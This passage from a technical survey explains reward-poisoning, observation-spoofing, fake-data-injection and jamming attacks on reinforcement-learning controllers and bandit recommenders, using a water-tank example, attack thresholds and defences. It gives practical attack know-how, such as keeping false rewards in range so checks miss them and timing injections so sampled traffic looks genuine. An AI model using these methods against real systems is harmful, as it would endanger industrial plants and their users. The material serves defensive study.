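r̃(s, a) + γV†(s′) < V†(s)

for every state s and every action a that the target policy does not choose there. (If the next state s′ is uncertain, V†(s′) stands for its average value.) In words, departing from the target policy for one step must always look like a loss.

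In the tank, let the target policy be to wait at both levels, and let x be the false reward for waiting in H. Waiting there forever is worth x/(1 − 0.9) = 10x, so V†(H) = 10x and V†(N) = 9x. Draining in H is worth −1 + 0.9 × 9x, or −1 + 8.1x. Waiting wins if

10x > −1 + 8.1x

which means that x must be above −1/1.9 = −0.526. The attacker has to raise the reward from −5 by at least 4.474. At the normal level (N), waiting already looks better than draining for any x above −1.11, so that level adds no further requirement.

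Huang and Zhu's general bound requires much less knowledge of the tank than this calculation. Falsifying every reward by at most Δ can change a Q-value by at most Δ/(1 − γ), because an error of Δ at every future step adds up to Δ(1 + γ + γ² + …). With γ = 0.9, changing the rewards by at most 0.1 changes no Q-value by more than 1. To make waiting the better choice in H, the attacker has to close a gap of 4.474 between two Q-values. At least one of them must move by half the gap, 2.237, so at least one reward must change by at least 0.1 × 2.237 ≈ 0.224.

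The real requirement is twenty times as large as the general bound. A factor of two arises because the bound covers an attacker who can alter every reward, raising one entry while lowering the other. If the tank's attacker can also lower the other three rewards, changing each of the four by 2.237 is enough. The remaining factor of ten comes from dividing by 1 − γ, which accounts for false amounts that favour one action over the other at every future step. In the tank, the agent can return to either level whichever action it takes first, so later false amounts count almost equally for both actions and only the first reward makes a difference.

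The general bound can be exact when the agent cannot undo a choice. If a vehicle chooses between two roads that never rejoin, an attacker can raise every later reward on one road and lower every later reward on the other, so that small falsifications add up to the full amount the bound allows. An assessor should therefore take the low figure seriously wherever an early action commits the agent for a long time.

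The effect of a false reward also changes abruptly at the threshold. When the false reward for waiting in H is below −0.526, the agent would wait there once and then drain, so raising the reward by 0.1 raises the Q-value by 0.1. Above the threshold, the agent keeps waiting and collects the false reward at every step, so raising it by 0.1 raises the Q-value by 1. Huang and Zhu describe this relationship as piecewise linear.

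Their results cover a fixed falsification. *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2020) also covers attackers who can change the falsification at every step. If the attacker changes each reward by at most Δ and the agent's step sizes shrink in the usual way, every Q-value eventually stays within Δ/(1 − γ) of its correct value. Two safety thresholds follow from this. Zhang, Ma and colleagues also prove that a fixed falsification succeeds if Δ exceeds (1 + γ)/2 times the largest gap between Q-values that the attacker has to overcome. The next table applies these results to the tank, together with the exact calculations above.

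| Largest change to any one reward | Consequence for the tank |
|---|---|
| Below 0.026 | The agent eventually learns the correct policy |
| Below 0.224 | No attack can make waiting in H the agent's lasting choice |
| Between 0.224 and 2.237 | No fixed falsification can do it, but the theorems do not rule out one that varies |
| Above 2.237 | Falsifying all four rewards can do it |
| Above 4.25 | The general theorem guarantees that a fixed falsification can do it |
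| Above 4.474 | Falsifying only the reward for waiting in H can do it |

The first threshold is so low because the margin in N is only 0.526. Zhang and colleagues suggest designing rewards so that the best action leads by a wide margin. Multiplying all the tank's rewards by ten would raise every threshold tenfold, but this helps only if the attacker's limit is a fixed amount. If the limit is the range of values that the agent accepts, it grows by the same factor, so the designer gains nothing.

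### Controlling one state through another

An attacker may be able to falsify only some of the rewards, for example those from one sensor. That can be enough to control the agent's actions in states where the rewards are intact, because each Q-value includes the value of the states that follow.

Suppose the attacker can alter only the reward for draining in H, and lowers it from −1 to −2.2. Draining is still the better action in H, but V(H) falls to −2.2 + 0.9 × (−10) = −11.2. This is just below −11.11, the threshold at which the agent switches from waiting to draining in N, as it did when an attacker blocked its drain commands. The agent therefore drains in N at every step, even though every reward it receives there is true. It also stops visiting H except when it explores, so the attacker rarely needs to falsify another reward.

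To steer the agent in the other direction, the attacker needs more extreme values. If the agent receives −10 for waiting in N and −6 for draining there, it prefers to stay at the high level and let the tank overflow, even though it receives the true penalty of −5 each time. A check that rejects rewards outside the tank's real range, −5 to 0, stops this attack. It does not stop the falsification to −2.2, or the one to −0.5 in the first example, because both values lie inside the range.

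Huang and Zhu give a condition under which an attacker who falsifies rewards in only some states can make the agent learn a target policy, whatever the true rewards are. The condition depends only on the transition probabilities, the discount factor and the target policy, so a defender with a model of the plant can test it with standard optimisation software. It fails, for instance, if both actions lead to the same next state from a state whose rewards are not falsified. False rewards elsewhere then change the value of both actions equally, so the agent's choice between them depends on the true rewards in that state.

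When the agent estimates values with a formula or a neural network instead of a table, a single false reward can distort the estimates for more states. Huang and Zhu simulated a walk along 20 states in which the agent estimates the future cost of each state with a quadratic curve. Raising the cost at the last state from 1 to 20 distorted the whole curve. Some of this change is appropriate, since a costly state makes its neighbours less attractive, but a curve with three parameters also cannot change at one end without changing elsewhere. They prove that the error in this setting again grows by at most 1/(1 − γ) times the falsification, measured as an average that gives more weight to frequently visited states.

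### Using the learner's efficiency against it

The thresholds describe what the agent learns eventually. An attacker on a live link also needs to know how soon the agent will adopt the target policy and how many false messages that will take. *Policy Teaching via Environment Poisoning* (Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues, 2020) answers both questions with one argument. The attacker designs a false environment in which the target policy is the best one, and the agent receives its rewards from there instead of from the real environment. Learners with a low-regret guarantee are attractive because they rarely take inferior actions in whatever environment they learn from. Every departure from the target policy is inferior in the false environment, so the same guarantee ensures that the agent rarely departs from that policy.

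Performance means the average reward per step, without discounting. The target policy must beat every other policy by a margin m. It is provably enough to check its "neighbours", the policies that differ from it in a single state. Checking every policy would be impractical in a large problem. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are 80 neighbours and about 95 trillion policies.

The attacker leaves the rewards for the target policy's own actions alone and lowers the reward for any other action a in state s by

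(ρ′ − ρ + m) / μ

if this is positive. Here ρ is the average reward of the target policy, ρ′ is that of the neighbour that takes action a in s, and μ is the share of time the neighbour spends in s.

In the tank, suppose the target policy is to drain at both levels, which gives an average reward of −1. The neighbour that waits in N averages −0.5 and spends half its time there. With m = 0.1, the attacker lowers the reward for waiting in N by (−0.5 + 1 + 0.1)/0.5 = 1.2, so the agent receives −1.2 instead of 0. The other neighbour, which waits in H, is already worse than the target policy, so the attacker does not need to change the reward for waiting there. The tank does not quite fit the theorem, which assumes that every policy keeps returning to every state, but the same calculation still works.

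Each time the agent waits in N and then drains in H, it receives −2.2 over two steps instead of −2, a loss of 0.2. A wait in H loses 4. A learner with a regret of 1,000 over a million steps can therefore depart from the target policy at most about 5,000 times, or on 0.5% of the steps. In the general theorem, the expected number of departures is likewise at most a constant divided by m, multiplied by the regret plus a fixed amount. As the run gets longer, the share of steps with a departure shrinks towards zero.

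The attacker has to alter a reward only when the agent takes an action outside the target policy, so the attacker sends fewer false messages as the agent learns that policy. Once the agent follows it, almost all the traffic is genuine, and an inspector who compares a random sample of recent messages with the plant's own records would probably find nothing wrong. Retesting actions that the agent has abandoned is more useful, with a measurement that does not cross the suspect link.

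Rakhsha and colleagues tested the attack in a small simulated environment with four states in a row and two actions, left and right. The target policy was always to go right. The learner used UCRL, an algorithm with a proven regret bound, but the attacker did not use knowledge of the learner's algorithm. Over 20 runs, the learner came to follow the target policy, and the average amount by which the attacker changed the reward per step fell towards zero. A variant that could also alter rewards for target actions could succeed with smaller changes to individual rewards. However, the total amount of change kept growing in proportion to time, because the attacker had to falsify rewards for actions that the learner kept taking.

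The attacker in this work knows the true rewards and transition probabilities but not the learning algorithm. For a standard industrial process, an outsider could plausibly have such a model. Under the theorem's conditions, the reward attack is always feasible if the false rewards can be any size, so the defender's practical protection is to limit the size of the rewards the agent accepts.

### Attackers who can see what the agent has learned

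The attacks described so far are non-adaptive, meaning that the false reward depends on the state and action but not on what the agent has learned. Zhang and colleagues compare them with adaptive attacks, in which the attacker can read the agent's Q-table at every step and adjust each false reward to it.

Consider an agent that has learned the tank's correct values and uses a step size of 0.1. One exploratory wait in H with a false reward of x changes the entry for waiting to

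0.9 × (−9.737) + 0.1 × (x − 4.737) = −9.237 + 0.1x

An attacker who knows the table can work out that x = 40 lifts the entry to −5.237, just above the −5.263 for draining, so a single false message makes the agent prefer to wait. Rejecting rewards above 0 removes most of the advantage of seeing the table. The best the attacker can then do is send 0 every time, which takes 22 exploratory waits, the same number as blocking the penalties of an agent that replaces missing rewards with 0.

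Zhang and colleagues' adaptive attack also uses rewards to lead the agent around. It begins with the target state farthest from the start, makes the route to that state look attractive, and changes the agent's preference when it arrives. It then turns to the next target state while keeping the earlier preferences in place. The cost of the attack is the number of steps on which the agent's table does not yet produce the target policy. If the attacker can send false rewards of any size and wants to control k states, the expected cost is at most

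k S A L/(1 − ε) + (A/(1 − ε)) × (A/ε)ᵏ × D

where S and A are the numbers of states and actions, L is the longest episode, ε is the share of steps on which the agent explores, and D is the longest expected travel time between two states. In environments such as grids, where D grows with at most the square of the number of states, the cost grows only polynomially with the size of the environment. It does grow exponentially with k. With two actions and 10% exploration, the factor (A/ε)ᵏ is 20 for one target state and 8,000 for three, so the guarantee is useful to an attacker who cares about a few states only.

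The corresponding bound for the fixed attack can grow exponentially with the number of states. A fixed attack succeeds only after the agent has tried every action in every state often enough, and an agent that explores by occasional random moves may take exponentially long to reach remote states.

The experiments used a Q-learning agent on a chain of five states, where each move has a reward of −0.1 and reaching the goal has a reward of 1. The attacker wanted the agent to walk away from the goal and into the wall. With changes of up to 0.2 per reward, the fixed attack left the agent off the target policy for 9,430 of 100,000 steps. The adaptive attack, with changes of up to 1, reduced this to about 30 steps, and a version refined by reinforcement learning reduced it to 13. Part of that difference comes from the larger limit. When each reward could change by at most 0.1, adaptive attacks did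 no better than fixed ones. On chains of 3 to 12 states, with a larger limit of 2, the number of steps off the target policy grew exponentially with chain length under the best fixed attack and linearly under the adaptive attacks.

On a 10 × 10 grid, the hand-designed adaptive attack took about 1,000 steps to impose the harder of two target policies, and refining it with reinforcement learning halved the number of steps. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning from scratch never achieved all the target actions in any of the four test problems, probably because it did not discover the remote target states. A defender who relies on an automatically trained attacker to test a system could therefore miss an attack that a person would design.

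The agent in these tests had a step size of 0.9, so each new message almost completely overwrote the old Q-table entry. This is unusually favourable to an adaptive attacker, and the step counts would be higher for a slower learner under the same limit. Reading the Q-table also requires access to the agent's computer, or a good enough copy of the agent built from intercepted messages. An attacker who can only alter packets starts with neither, but a man-in-the-middle attacker who sees every message from the start and knows the algorithm could reconstruct the table exactly.

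### Attacks on neural-network learners, 2020 to 2022

Larger agents store their policy in a neural network, so an attacker cannot calculate how a false reward changes a single table entry. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020), in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*, studied agents that collect a batch of experience, update the policy and repeat. Their attacker does not know the environment and can alter only a limited number of batches, with a limit on the total change within each.

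To decide when to act, the attacker keeps a copy of the agent's policy, simulates the next update once with the true data and once with falsified data, and compares the resulting policies. It uses its attack budget on the batches where the difference is among the largest so far. To decide how to alter a batch, it trains its own network on the true data to estimate the value of each state, then pushes the agent towards actions that lead to low-value states.

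The tests covered four algorithms (including PPO and A2C) and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a two-legged robot walk. The targeted falsification reduced the agents' reward more than random changes of the same size, and timing the changes carefully reduced it further in almost every case. Random changes often did little harm and sometimes improved learning. In a separate test on two of the tasks, the attack taught agents always to push to the right. The attack still worked, though less well, when the attacker knew which algorithm the agent used but could not read its policy and had to imitate it from intercepted data.

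Xu, Zeng and Singh (2022), in *Efficient Reward Poisoning Attacks on Online Deep Reinforcement Learning*, point out that Sun and colleagues' attacker must see a whole batch before altering any of it. This is not possible on a live link if the agent receives each reward as it occurs, because the early rewards have already arrived by the time the attacker sees the late ones. The attack also needs more computing power than the agent does.

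Xu and colleagues drop these requirements. Their attacker sees only the current state, action and reward, knows neither the algorithm nor the environment's dynamics, and has little memory. Its budget limits how many steps it may alter and by how much. The attack again uses a false environment with its own reward function. Few regret guarantees exist for neural-network learners, so Xu and colleagues assume that, in any stable environment, a competent learner ends up near the best policy and mostly takes near-best actions while learning.

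Xu and colleagues tested the attack on DQN, PPO, SAC and other algorithms in classic control tasks and simulated robot movement. It significantly reduced the performance of the learned policy in most cases by falsifying a small fraction of the rewards. This shows that the attack can work without inside knowledge, but the environments and learners are now several years old, so a current system might fare differently. They also found that an earlier robust algorithm had passed its tests against a simple reward-flipping attack that does comparatively little damage. A claim of robustness to false rewards should therefore name the attacks used to test it.

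### Adding false records without changing true ones

Some systems learn from rewards supplied by the public. A recommendation service, for example, may learn from users' ratings, which an attacker can influence by opening fake accounts, without tampering with the network. Such an attacker cannot change what genuine users submit and has to stay within the rating scale. *Practical Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits via Fake Data Injection* (Zeng, He and colleagues, 2025) analyses this weaker attacker for bandits, learners that repeatedly choose among a fixed set of options and have no changing state.

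Their main example is the UCB algorithm, which chooses the option with the highest score

average reward + 3σ√(log t / N)

where t is the number of records so far, N is the number of records for that option, and σ measures how much rewards vary. The second term is a bonus for options with few records. A fake low rating reduces a rival option's score in two ways, since it lowers the average and also, by raising N, shrinks the bonus that would lead the agent to try the option again.

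The simulation ran for up to a million records with σ = 0.5. Once a rival has 346 records, its bonus stays at or below 0.3 for the entire run. If fake ratings bring its average more than 0.3 below a cautious estimate for the attacker's favourite, UCB should not choose the rival again. Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the rival averages 0.8 and the cautious estimate for the favourite is 0.6. The attacker has to bring the rival's average down to 0.3, which takes 346 × (0.8 − 0.3)/0.3 ≈ 577 ratings of zero. Nine such rivals would require about 5,200 fake ratings in a million records.

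Zeng and colleagues prove that the number of fake records grows only logarithmically with the length of the run, while the learner chooses the option the attacker prefers almost every time. The attacker can also add the fake records in small batches, with pauses calculated so that the learner does not return to the competing option between batches. Similar results hold for other common bandit algorithms because they also eventually stop trying options that look inferior.

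The main theorem assumes that the lowest rating is far below the favourite's average. With the simulation's settings, this gap would have to be about 5.7, which is impossible on a scale from 0 to 1. Zeng and colleagues also give a weaker condition, checked at the moment of injection, that can hold on such a scale once the favourite has collected enough genuine ratings. They report that the 2026 paper *Beyond Reward Suppression* shows that an attack can succeed even when the favourite's average is at the bottom of the scale.

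The simulation used ten films from MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, and the attacker tried to make the learner choose the least popular one. At a million records, the learner chose that film 99.68% of the time, whether the attacker added the fakes all at once or in batches of ten. When the same number of fakes arrived at random times, it chose the film only 0.02% of the time. As with lost readings, a test with random timing would not reveal the danger.

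The ratings were random draws based on each film's stored average, not responses from live users, and the learner accepted every record. The model leaves out differences in users' tastes and any filtering of suspicious accounts that a real platform may do. The analysis also assumes that genuine ratings arrive only for the option the learner has just chosen. If people keep rating the suppressed films anyway, their ratings dilute the fake ones. If those genuine ratings arrive at a steady rate, the attacker may have to keep adding fakes at a steady rate too, so a small number would no longer be enough. Collecting some feedback that does not depend on the learner's choices is therefore a defence, although the learner gives up reward if it has to show inferior options to collect that feedback.

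Zeng and colleagues leave the extension to reinforcement learning open. A fake record for a reinforcement learning agent would need a plausible state and next state as well as an action and a reward. In many control systems, the agent should also receive exactly one reward per step, so it can discard extra messages by checking authenticated sequence numbers. A rating service cannot detect extra ratings by counting them, because it does not know in advance how many genuine users will respond.

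## When observations are falsified

A false reward harms the agent only through what it learns, but a false observation can also make it send the wrong command immediately. Suppose the tank is at the high level (H) but the agent reads N. It waits, and the tank overflows. A fixed controller would make the same mistake, which lowers the discounted reward by 4.474.

The learner also records the overflow under the wrong state, as an agent using hold-last does when a reading is lost. With a step size of 0.1, false readings on two successive visits to H are enough to make it prefer draining at the normal level (N). It then drains at N eight times in a row before it tries waiting again, even though all the readings are true by then.

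### Altered messages and spoofed sensors

An attacker can falsify a reading by changing the sensor's message in transit or by giving the sensor a false signal to measure. Message authentication detects a changed message but not a false signal, because the sensor measures that signal correctly and sends a genuine message. To detect a false signal, the defender has to authenticate the signal that the sensor receives or compare the reading with those of other sensors.

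*GPS Spoofing Attacks on AI-based Navigation Systems with Obstacle Avoidance in UAV* (Jung, Hong and Yoon, 2025) studies a drone whose learned policy uses a camera's depth image and the distance and direction to its destination. The drone calculates the distance and direction from its satellite position. Because one neural network handles both steering and obstacle avoidance, a false position can change how the drone responds to an obstacle that its camera sees correctly. The PX4 autopilot, a widely used flight controller, rejects positions that differ too much from its own prediction, but it has to tolerate ordinary sensor error. In the experiments, attacks succeeded both without this check and with false positions close enough to the prediction to pass it.

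Training against one kind of false observation may not protect an agent from another. Panda, Perrusquía and Guo (2025), in *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments*, simulated a drone avoiding moving obstacles while an attacker shifts the drone's satellite position reading by a constant amount. With the best existing robust training method, the drone completed only about 20–24% of missions, fewer than with no robust training. Panda and colleagues trained their own policy on increasingly strong false observations, keeping the distribution of its temporal-difference errors similar from one stage to the next, and it completed 99–100%.

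The training did not include satellite spoofing, so the result shows that robustness can carry over to a new attack. Panda and colleagues also prove a limit on how much performance can drop, but it covers only attacks that produce temporal-difference errors close to those in the last training stage, and an attacker may not stay within that range.

### The map from the true state to the reported one

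Huang and colleagues model falsified observations with a map K, which gives the probability that the agent sees each possible state, given the true one. K covers both altered messages and spoofed sensors, since the agent receives the same false reading either way. It has the same form as the observation probabilities in a partially observable Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that cannot see the full state. Those probabilities usually describe an imperfect sensor, but here the attacker chooses them.

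The harm depends on how much information about the true state reaches the agent. If K gives every state a different false label, the agent still has all the information it needs. If K gives two states the same label, the agent cannot tell them apart from the current reading. Its earlier readings and actions then help to predict what happens next, as *Q-Learning for MDPs with General Spaces* (2021) points out for noisy observations. The reported states therefore no longer form the Markov decision process that ordinary Q-learning assumes.

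Q-values may converge even when observations are falsified. *Q-Learning for Stochastic Control under General Information Structures and Non-Markovian Environments* (2023) proves that they converge in non-Markovian environments under two conditions, ergodicity (roughly, long-run averages do not depend on the starting point) and positivity. As with false rewards, convergence is no evidence that the observations were true, and the resulting policy can be very bad.

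Suppose the attacker always reports N but leaves the rewards unaltered, and the agent gathers experience by waiting at random on one step in ten and draining on the rest. Most of its waits follow a drain, when the tank really is at N, so only one wait in ten brings a penalty. The average reward is −0.5 for waiting and −1 for draining, so the agent learns that waiting is better. If it then stops learning and waits at every step, its average reward falls to −5.

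*Convergence of Finite Memory Q-Learning for POMDPs* (2021) improves on this by giving the agent a short window of past observations and actions. In the tank example, the last action is enough. But neither convergence result helps if the attacker keeps changing the map as the agent learns.

### A tank with its labels swapped

Suppose the attacker swaps the two labels, so that the agent reads H when the tank is at N and N when it is at H, but leaves the rewards unchanged. A fixed controller then waits and receives −5 per step if the tank was at the high level when the swap began, or drains and receives −1 per step if it was at the normal level.

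A learner does better because it receives −5 when it reads N and waits, and 0 when it reads H and waits, so it eventually learns to wait when it reads H and drain when it reads N. Once the agent has adapted, the tank alternates between its two levels as before, and the agent again averages −0.5 for as long as the swap lasts.

The damage comes when the swap ends, because the agent now waits in H and drains in N. If it has stopped learning and the tank is at H, the tank overflows indefinitely, with a reward of −5 per step. If it is still learning, with a step size of 0.1, it starts draining after two overflows. It then reaches N, where its Q-values left over from the swap are −5.263 for draining and −9.737 for waiting. Without exploration, it drains there 288 times in a row before it tries waiting, incurring twice the necessary penalty.

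The agent has to relearn in a similar way when the swap begins, so an attacker who keeps switching the labels can prevent it from ever benefiting from what it has learned. Performance is also likely to get worse at first when an operator removes the attacker.

### A tank that never appears to fill

Now suppose the attacker reports N whenever the tank is at H and replaces each overflow penalty with 0. A trained agent already waits when it reads N, so the tank rises to H and then overflows at every step. This attacker doesn't have to wait for the agent to explore at H, as an attacker who falsifies only the rewards would.

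At every step, the agent records a wait in N, a reward of 0 and a return to N. As with blocked penalties and zero-filling, it learns that waiting carries no penalty, and it loses 5 per step until the attack ends.

If the attacker can falsify the level but not the rewards, the agent still receives the overflow penalties. It drains after two of them, and if it keeps learning, it ends up draining almost all the time. The table shows the long-run results for an agent that learns throughout and has no memory of past actions.

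| What the attacker falsifies | What the agent learns to do | Average reward in the log | Real average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Wait in N, drain in H | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Labels swapped, rewards true | Wait when it reads H, drain when it reads N | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Level always N, rewards true | Drain almost all the time | About −1 | About −1 |
| Level always N, overflow penalties replaced by 0 | Wait all the time | 0 | −5 |

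Accurate rewards thus limit the loss to about 1 per step instead of 5. A fixed controller that always reads N would also lose 5 per step, so learning helps here as long as the rewards are accurate.

This protection works only if the reward is independent of the falsified observation. A separate overflow gauge with its own authenticated messages would meet this requirement. If the agent calculates its reward from the level reading, an attacker who keeps that reading at N achieves the result in the last row. The agent must also receive some penalties before the protection works, so it cannot replace a safety limit where a single wrong action could destroy the equipment.

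An agent that knows how the tank works could recognise this attack, because waiting in N must lead to H. A false reading is harder to detect in a plant that behaves more randomly.

### Random relabelling and the claim of invincibility

An agent that knows its labels are swapped can swap them back. Lu, Lai and Xu (2025), in *Provably Invincible Adversarial Attacks on Reinforcement Learning Systems*, argue that many earlier attacks have this weakness because they turn the true environment into a false one in a fixed way. Their attacker instead chooses at random which environment the agent sees, and keeps to that choice until training ends.

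Suppose the tank's level sensor may be wired backwards, so that N means high, and that both wirings are equally likely. The agent would normally discover the wiring from experience. But before training, the attacker tosses a coin to decide whether to swap the labels throughout. Whatever the true wiring, the agent is then equally likely to see either version of the labels, so it cannot learn the wiring from its training data. Knowing about the coin toss does not help, because the agent does not know the result.

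The attack stops when training ends, and the agent must then choose a policy. If it guesses wrong about the wiring, the tank may overflow at every step. It can avoid that risk by draining at every step, but its average reward is then −1 instead of −0.5.

In the general version, the attacker minimises the mutual information between the true environment X and the false environment Y that the agent sees, subject to a limit on the average cost of the changes. Mutual information measures how many bits of information Y contains about X. Regret here is the discounted reward the agent loses by using the policy it adopts after training instead of the best policy for X. It is measured from the starting state where this loss is largest and averaged over the possible pairs of X and Y.

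Lu and colleagues assume that each possible environment has a different best policy, and that any other policy loses more than some amount ε from at least one starting state. They prove that

regret ≥ ε × Pₑ

where Pₑ is the probability that the best possible guess of X from Y is wrong. An agent with the right policy would in effect have identified X, so it cannot have the right policy more often than it can guess X. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, then gives

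Pₑ ≥ (H(X|Y) − 1) / log₂ M

where M is the number of possible environments and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty about X, in bits, that remains after seeing Y. With six equally likely environments and a Y that reveals nothing, H(X|Y) is log₂ 6 = 2.585, so Pₑ is at least 0.61. The true value is 5/6. With two environments, the formula gives only zero, although the agent's best guess is wrong half the time, so for small problems it is better to calculate Pₑ directly.

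The first experiment used three states, three actions and two equally likely environments. The agent knew the attacker's method and used the best policy available to it, a compromise that differed from the best policy for either environment. Its regret was 3.84, or about 44.3% of the value it would have had without the attack.

The harm in this result comes from the loss of information, which the attacker can cause with or without randomness. In a version with a cost limit, making the first environment look like the second cost 1.5, and the reverse cost 2. By these figures, choosing which environment to show by coin toss would cost 0.875 on average. Always showing the second would cost only 0.75 and would hide the truth just as well, much as always reporting N hides the tank's level.

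The second experiment used tabular Q-learning on a 12-cell grid, where the agent moved in its chosen direction with probability 0.8 or 0.2. The random attack caused more regret than a fixed attack that the agent could reverse. The agent used the policy it had learned, so the experiment did not test how well an informed defence would do.

In another test, the attacker relabelled three states at random, choosing among the six possible arrangements, and left the rewards unchanged. The agent estimated the transition probabilities from runs of 100 steps, and its regret kept growing over 20 training episodes. But because all nine rewards in this environment were different, an agent that knew the reward table could have worked out the true state from each reward and undone the relabelling.

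The claim of invincibility therefore holds only under certain assumptions:

- The true environment is one of a finite number of possibilities with known probabilities, and each has a different best policy. If one policy works well in all of them, the attacker gains little.
- The agent has no other source of information about the environment, such as informative rewards, a trusted sensor or an engineer's knowledge of the plant.
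- The attacker can afford enough changes to hide the truth.
- The attack affects only training, and the agent does not learn afterwards. An online learner that later receives true observations can correct its policy, though the correction may be costly.

Under these assumptions, no defence can avoid the regret in the bound. The theorem does not rule out a defence for an online learner that has other evidence or keeps learning after the attack.

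### Falsifying rewards and next states together

An attacker can combine false rewards with false observations without a complete model of the plant. Li, Zhang and Wu (2024), in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments*, studied a man-in-the-middle who tries to teach the agent a target policy. The attacker sees the states, actions and rewards but does not know the transition probabilities or the agent's learning algorithm. All it must know about the plant is which states can follow each state and action, and it could learn this by observing the traffic beforehand.

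The attacker can replace any reward. For each state and action, there is also a certain probability that it replaces the next state with one drawn at random from the possible next states. A check for impossible transitions would therefore not detect the false states. In the tank, each action has only one possible next level, so this attacker could falsify the rewards but not the level readings.

The attacker aims to make each target action's Q-value exceed those of the alternatives by a set margin while changing the data as little as possible. The false rewards and next states must also be consistent with each other, so that the agent learns the Q-values the attacker wants. Penalising any mismatch directly is difficult because the penalty is the square of an average over next states. Estimating its gradient would require two independent next states from the same state and action, but a live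 plant supplies only one at a time.

Li and colleagues avoid this difficulty with bilevel optimisation, in which one problem contains another. In the inner problem, the attacker finds the false rewards that fit a given set of Q-values and a given rate of false next states. In the outer problem, it adjusts the Q-values and the rate to keep the changes small and maintain the margin. The attacker improves both solutions slightly with each batch of data it intercepts.

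The attack was tested on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. At one junction, the normal route to the goal went right, but the attacker wanted the agent to go down through cells with a penalty of 5. The attacker raised the reward for moving down and lowered the reward for moving right. Over five runs, the agent learned to go down, with the intended margin of 1. When the researchers penalised false next states more heavily in the optimisation, the attacker used fewer of them and changed the rewards more.

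The experiment made learning easier than it would be on a live link. In every round, the agent received a new record for each state and action, so it did not have to explore. An online learner also uses the reading it has just recorded as the next state to choose its next command, so a false reading would change that command too. In this model, however, the records always start from the true state. Li and colleagues leave a proof of convergence to future work. Their result shows that a combined attack can work without a model of the plant's dynamics, but it gives little indication of how many false messages a real attack would need.

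### The attacker's own decision problem

An attacker also has to plan ahead, because a false observation now affects which attacks are possible later. McMahan, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning*, prove that planning the best attack on a fixed policy is a Markov decision process. The attacker's state is the true state plus whatever the agent and environment have exchanged so far in that step. The attacker's actions are the replacements it can make without arousing suspicion, and it can be rewarded for the agent's loss or for making the agent match a target policy.

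Against a fixed policy, the attacker can use ordinary planning or reinforcement learning, and the computation grows only polynomially with the size of the problem if the number of possible rewards is finite. A defender can use the same calculation to find the worst score the policy could receive under a given threat model. An online learner's policy changes with every message, so the attacker's state would have to include the whole Q-table, which makes the problem far larger.

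To find the best defence, McMahan and colleagues model the conflict as a Stackelberg game, in which the agent commits to a policy and the attacker responds. The agent chooses the policy that does best against the attacker's best response. If the agent sees the true state and the attacker can only falsify rewards, falsify commands or move the system to another state, the agent can compute this policy efficiently by working backwards from the last step. If the attacker can falsify observations, even finding an approximately optimal defence is NP-hard, and the best policy may depend on the whole history.

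The tank example shows why history helps. If the attacker can report any level, it can report N at every step, which gives the agent no more information than a missing reading would. The agent can then guarantee only what it could in a long outage: −1 per step by always draining, −0.95 by choosing at random, or −0.5 if it remembers its last action.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* that a random policy can beat every deterministic one when an adversary falsifies observations and the agent has no memory. Their work belongs to an earlier line of research on small changes to the inputs of trained policies. They also trained policies to act almost the same on similar inputs, which made the policies significantly more robust in tests on ten simulated tasks and games. *Robust Reinforcement Learning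 on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021) then trained agents against an adversary that also learned.

Newer attacks need less information. *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems* (2026) describes an attacker that prepares using only recordings of safe behaviour, without access to the policy's parameters. Such studies measure the harm to a fixed policy's actions but do not show what an online learner would learn from the false inputs. A man-in-the-middle can also make large changes to observations unless the agent checks for them.

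McMahan and colleagues demonstrated their defence on a 10 × 10 grid with lava cells. The agent had 20 steps, earned 1 for each step at the goal and lost 20 each time it entered lava. The attacker could act only in two unmonitored corner regions. Without an attack, the agent's best policy earned 3. The best attack on its observations reduced this to −100, and the best attack on its commands to −160. The defended policy took a path between the two regions and still earned 3.

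The defence caused no loss because an equally short path avoided both regions. If every route passed through one of them, some loss would be unavoidable. McMahan and colleagues warn that even the best policy may be of little use against an attacker with too much freedom, so the defender also needs detection to restrict what the attacker can change unnoticed. *Fundamental Limits of Man-in-the-Middle Attack Detection in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines the limits of such detection.

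## Agents that manage radio channels and networks under jamming

Some agents manage the radio link itself by choosing the channel, the transmit power or which user gets the next piece of spectrum. Their reward is the amount of data that gets through. A jammer who drowns out a transmission both lowers the agent's performance and gives it a low reward for the channel it chose.

In the tank example, jamming made rewards disappear. Here the agent receives a low reward that is accurate, because the transmission did fail, so message authentication cannot reject it. The jammer has less control than an attacker who falsifies reward messages, since interference can lower a reward but not raise it, but the jammer needs only a transmitter within range, not access to the network.

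Suppose an agent chooses between channel A, where 90% of transmissions succeed, and channel B, where 60% do. If a jammer hits more than one in three transmissions on A, its success rate drops below 60% and the agent learns to use B. That is the right choice while the jamming lasts. When it stops, the agent still rates A below B, and it loses up to 0.3 successful transmissions per slot until it has tried A often enough to correct the estimate. The jammer can also keep the agent on B with little jamming. If the agent tries A in one slot in twenty, the jammer only needs to hit slightly more than a third of those attempts, or less than 2% of all slots.

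### Jammers that follow a fixed rule

Learning can also help the agent avoid the jammer. Sagduyu, Erpek and colleagues (2025), in *How to Combat Reactive and Dynamic Jamming Attacks with Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a jammer that listens for a transmission and interferes only if the power it receives exceeds a threshold. The jammer saves energy by using a threshold of 0.4 after a slot in which it jammed and 0.2 otherwise. The transmitter uses Q-learning to choose its power, from 0 to 1, and knows only whether the jammer hit its last transmission.

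The transmitter does best by keeping the power that reaches the jammer just below the lower threshold. When half its power reaches the jammer, it can transmit at just under 0.4. With receiver noise of 0.1, this gives a data rate of log₂(1 + 0.4/0.1), or about 2.3 bits per second per hertz. When the jammer moves closer and receives all of the transmitted power, the transmitter has to stay under 0.2, and the rate falls to about 1.6. If the transmitter uses full power, the jammer hits every transmission and the rate is close to zero.

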